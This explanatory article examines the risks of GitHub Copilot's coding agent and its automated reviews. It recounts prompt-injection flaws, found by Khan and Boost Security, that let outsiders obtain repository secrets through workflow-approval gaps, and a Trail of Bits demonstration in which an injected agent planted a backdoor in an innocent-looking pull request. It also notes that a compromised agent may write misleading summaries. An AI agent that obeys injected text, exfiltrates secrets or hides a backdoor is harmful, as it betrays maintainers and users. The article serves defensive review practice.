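Since September 2026, the required approval need not come from a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot code review submit an approval that counts towards the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended full automatic reviews to the coding agent's own pull requests. GitHub announced no exception for those pull requests, so an organisation that turns on Copilot approvals may be letting one Copilot product approve another's work.

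A person would still have to merge the change, but perhaps no one else would have read it. Code review also takes its custom instructions from the branch under review, which the coding agent can edit. Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, and they should at least exclude workflow files and the files that contain Copilot's instructions.

### The flaw that Khan and Boost Security found

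On 21 May 2025, two days after the agent's release, the security researcher Adnan Khan reported a way around workflow approval. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Khan explains that GitHub required approval for workflow runs the agent started, but not for every run an outsider could start. The text a maintainer had checked could also differ from the text the agent read. An outsider could use these weaknesses together to obtain the repository's secrets after a maintainer had only assigned an issue.

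Boost Security's *Split-Second Side Doors* describes the same flaw, which the company found independently and reported on 3 June. GitHub marked that report as a duplicate the next day.

GitHub fixed the gap in workflow approval within two days of Khan's report (his post gives both 22 and 23 May). In July, it fixed the mismatch between what the maintainer saw and what the agent read. Since 8 December 2025, GitHub Actions has always used the default branch's definition for the kind of workflow involved. If the agent writes or edits such a workflow on its own branch, its edits don't affect those runs until someone merges them.

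Khan also reported a second problem to GitHub involving the same general behaviour, and is withholding the details until GitHub fixes it. The problem was still present when he tested it on 2 December 2025. His timeline ends there, six days before the change to Actions, so it does not show whether that change fixed the problem. But he writes that outsiders can no longer alter an issue, trick the agent and run workflows without approval, which suggests that the second problem works differently or requires more from the victim.

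Boost Security concludes that an approval should apply only to the exact version a person checked. Workflow approval now comes close to this, since workflows wait for approval again each time the agent pushes. For review before merge, GitHub can dismiss an approval when someone changes the code afterwards, but owners have to turn this on.

### What automatic checks can do for a reviewer

In August 2025, Trail of Bits used an injection to make the agent produce an innocent-looking pull request on the company's own test project. The pull request contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get into the program, in a file that reviewers seldom read. The demonstration showed that this can happen, but it did not measure how often it does or how many reviewers would miss it.

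Two months later, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* announced checks that run before the agent finishes a pull request. CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis tool, searches the new code for security flaws. Another check compares newly added packages with the GitHub Advisory Database, which lists known malware and vulnerabilities. Secret scanning looks for passwords and keys the agent has left in the code. The agent's work then also goes through Copilot code review.

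These checks save a reviewer some tedious work, such as remembering which versions of a package have a serious vulnerability. But the database doesn't include malicious packages that nobody has reported, and CodeQL doesn't check whether a change is what she wanted. If an injection makes the agent add a well-written feature that sends recipes to a stranger, the code may contain none of the flaws CodeQL looks for. The reviewer has to notice that the feature doesn't belong in a rounding fix.

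The agent also tries to fix any problems the checks find, and summarises its work in the pull request. The summary is useful after an ordinary mistake, but after an injection a compromised agent may have written it. A reviewer who suspects this should also read the session log and confirm that the checks ran, because administrators can turn them off individually. GitHub gives slow CodeQL analysis as a reason to do so.

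In June 2026, GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* reported that the checks had prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October. GitHub did not give the number of pull requests checked or estimate how many problems the checks had missed. The figure is a reason to leave the checks on, but a reviewer can't use it to judge how carefully she still needs to read the code.

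### How people review agents' pull requests

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on Copilot. The researchers used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents, to study 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests in popular public repositories. The sample contained 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half and compared the approval rates.

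Among 241 people who reviewed Copilot's work, 28.1% of the earlier half of reviews were approvals. The rate rose by 9.1 percentage points in the later half (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3 points). The rates are low partly because many reviews contain only comments, with no approval or request for changes. For the other three agents that the researchers analysed separately, the change was smaller and the confidence interval included zero.

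"Copilot" here almost certainly means the coding agent. Yu and colleagues call it Copilot Autofix, which is a different GitHub product, but *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that AIDev identifies agents partly by their accounts, and gives the coding agent's account as its example. GitHub released the agent on 19 May 2025, so the Copilot figures cover only about its first ten weeks.

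Across all the agents, comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning people got used to the agents and looked less carefully. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

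That is suggestive, but the study did not measure whether the agents' code improved, as its authors acknowledge. The drop in comments could also mean that reviewers found fewer faults, and developers may have learned which tasks to give an agent. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that approval rose gradually, while the comments people did write stayed about as varied and specific as before. This is weak evidence against the idea that reviewers had stopped reading.

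In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging trend across 2,860 public repositories. The share of merged agent pull requests with no recorded human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the figure of about 14% for human-written ones. This is compatible with the findings on approval rates, since more pull requests can get a review while individual reviewers become quicker to approve.

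The same study found that reviews of agents' work often lack a second person. In the average project, the person who started the agent was the only human involved in 40.1% of merged agent pull requests. For human-written pull requests, the author was the only human involved in 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues note that the person who started the agent could count as either an independent reviewer or the author. GitHub's rule on required approvals excludes that person, which fits counting them as the author.

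Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of the agents' changes to tests received no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Workflows run tests, so a harmful test could reach secrets that the finished program never accesses. Maintainers may consider tests low-risk because users never run them. The study combines all agents, so these figures may not hold for Copilot.

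*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset had no recorded review, and that AI systems alone had reviewed most of the rest. But OpenAI's Codex produced almost two thirds of that sample, compared with about 15% for Copilot. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that 98.2% of Codex pull requests received no comments, while Copilot's received the most of any agent and had the lowest acceptance rate. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) also ranked Copilot first for comments and last for merges among five agents. At least in popular public projects in 2025, reviewers generally did not accept Copilot's work without scrutiny.

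### Approval fatigue and the cost of waiting

None of these studies measured workflow approval. The closest evidence is about the prompts AI assistants show when they ask permission to act. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said their attention slipped the longer they used these tools. They accepted familiar prompts without much thought, and some did no review at all under deadline pressure. The workflow button probably has the same problem, because it looks the same for harmless and dangerous changes, and most changes are harmless.

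*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers who found an agent's code hard to review sometimes treated passing tests as evidence that it was correct. A maintainer who works this way approves a workflow run to avoid reading the code, even though she needs to read it before she can approve the run safely.

Khan predicts that developers who tire of approving workflows will automate the approval, perhaps with a quick check by another language model. The original task would then be the last thing a person read before the agent's code ran. GitHub's setting has a similar effect and doesn't require the model's check.

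Whether to use the setting should depend mainly on what the workflows can access. If they have no secrets and only a read-only token, as they might in a project that just runs tests, approval protects little and waiting for it is mostly a nuisance. If any of them can publish a release or change the repository, a delay of a few hours is a much smaller problem than having to replace stolen keys and warn users. Since the setting applies to the whole repository, an administrator has to judge by the most privileged workflow that the agent's code could trigger.

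Owners can also reduce the number of runs that need approval by separating jobs that use important secrets from those that don't. Boost Security recommends keeping such secrets in a protected environment, a GitHub feature that makes a job wait for a named reviewer's approval before it can use them. The recipe converter's owners could give the ordinary tests no secrets and a read-only token, and put the publishing key in a protected environment. They could then skip workflow approval with much less risk. The tests would run immediately, and a maintainer would see a request only when a job needed the key. These requests would be rare enough that she might read the code before approving them.
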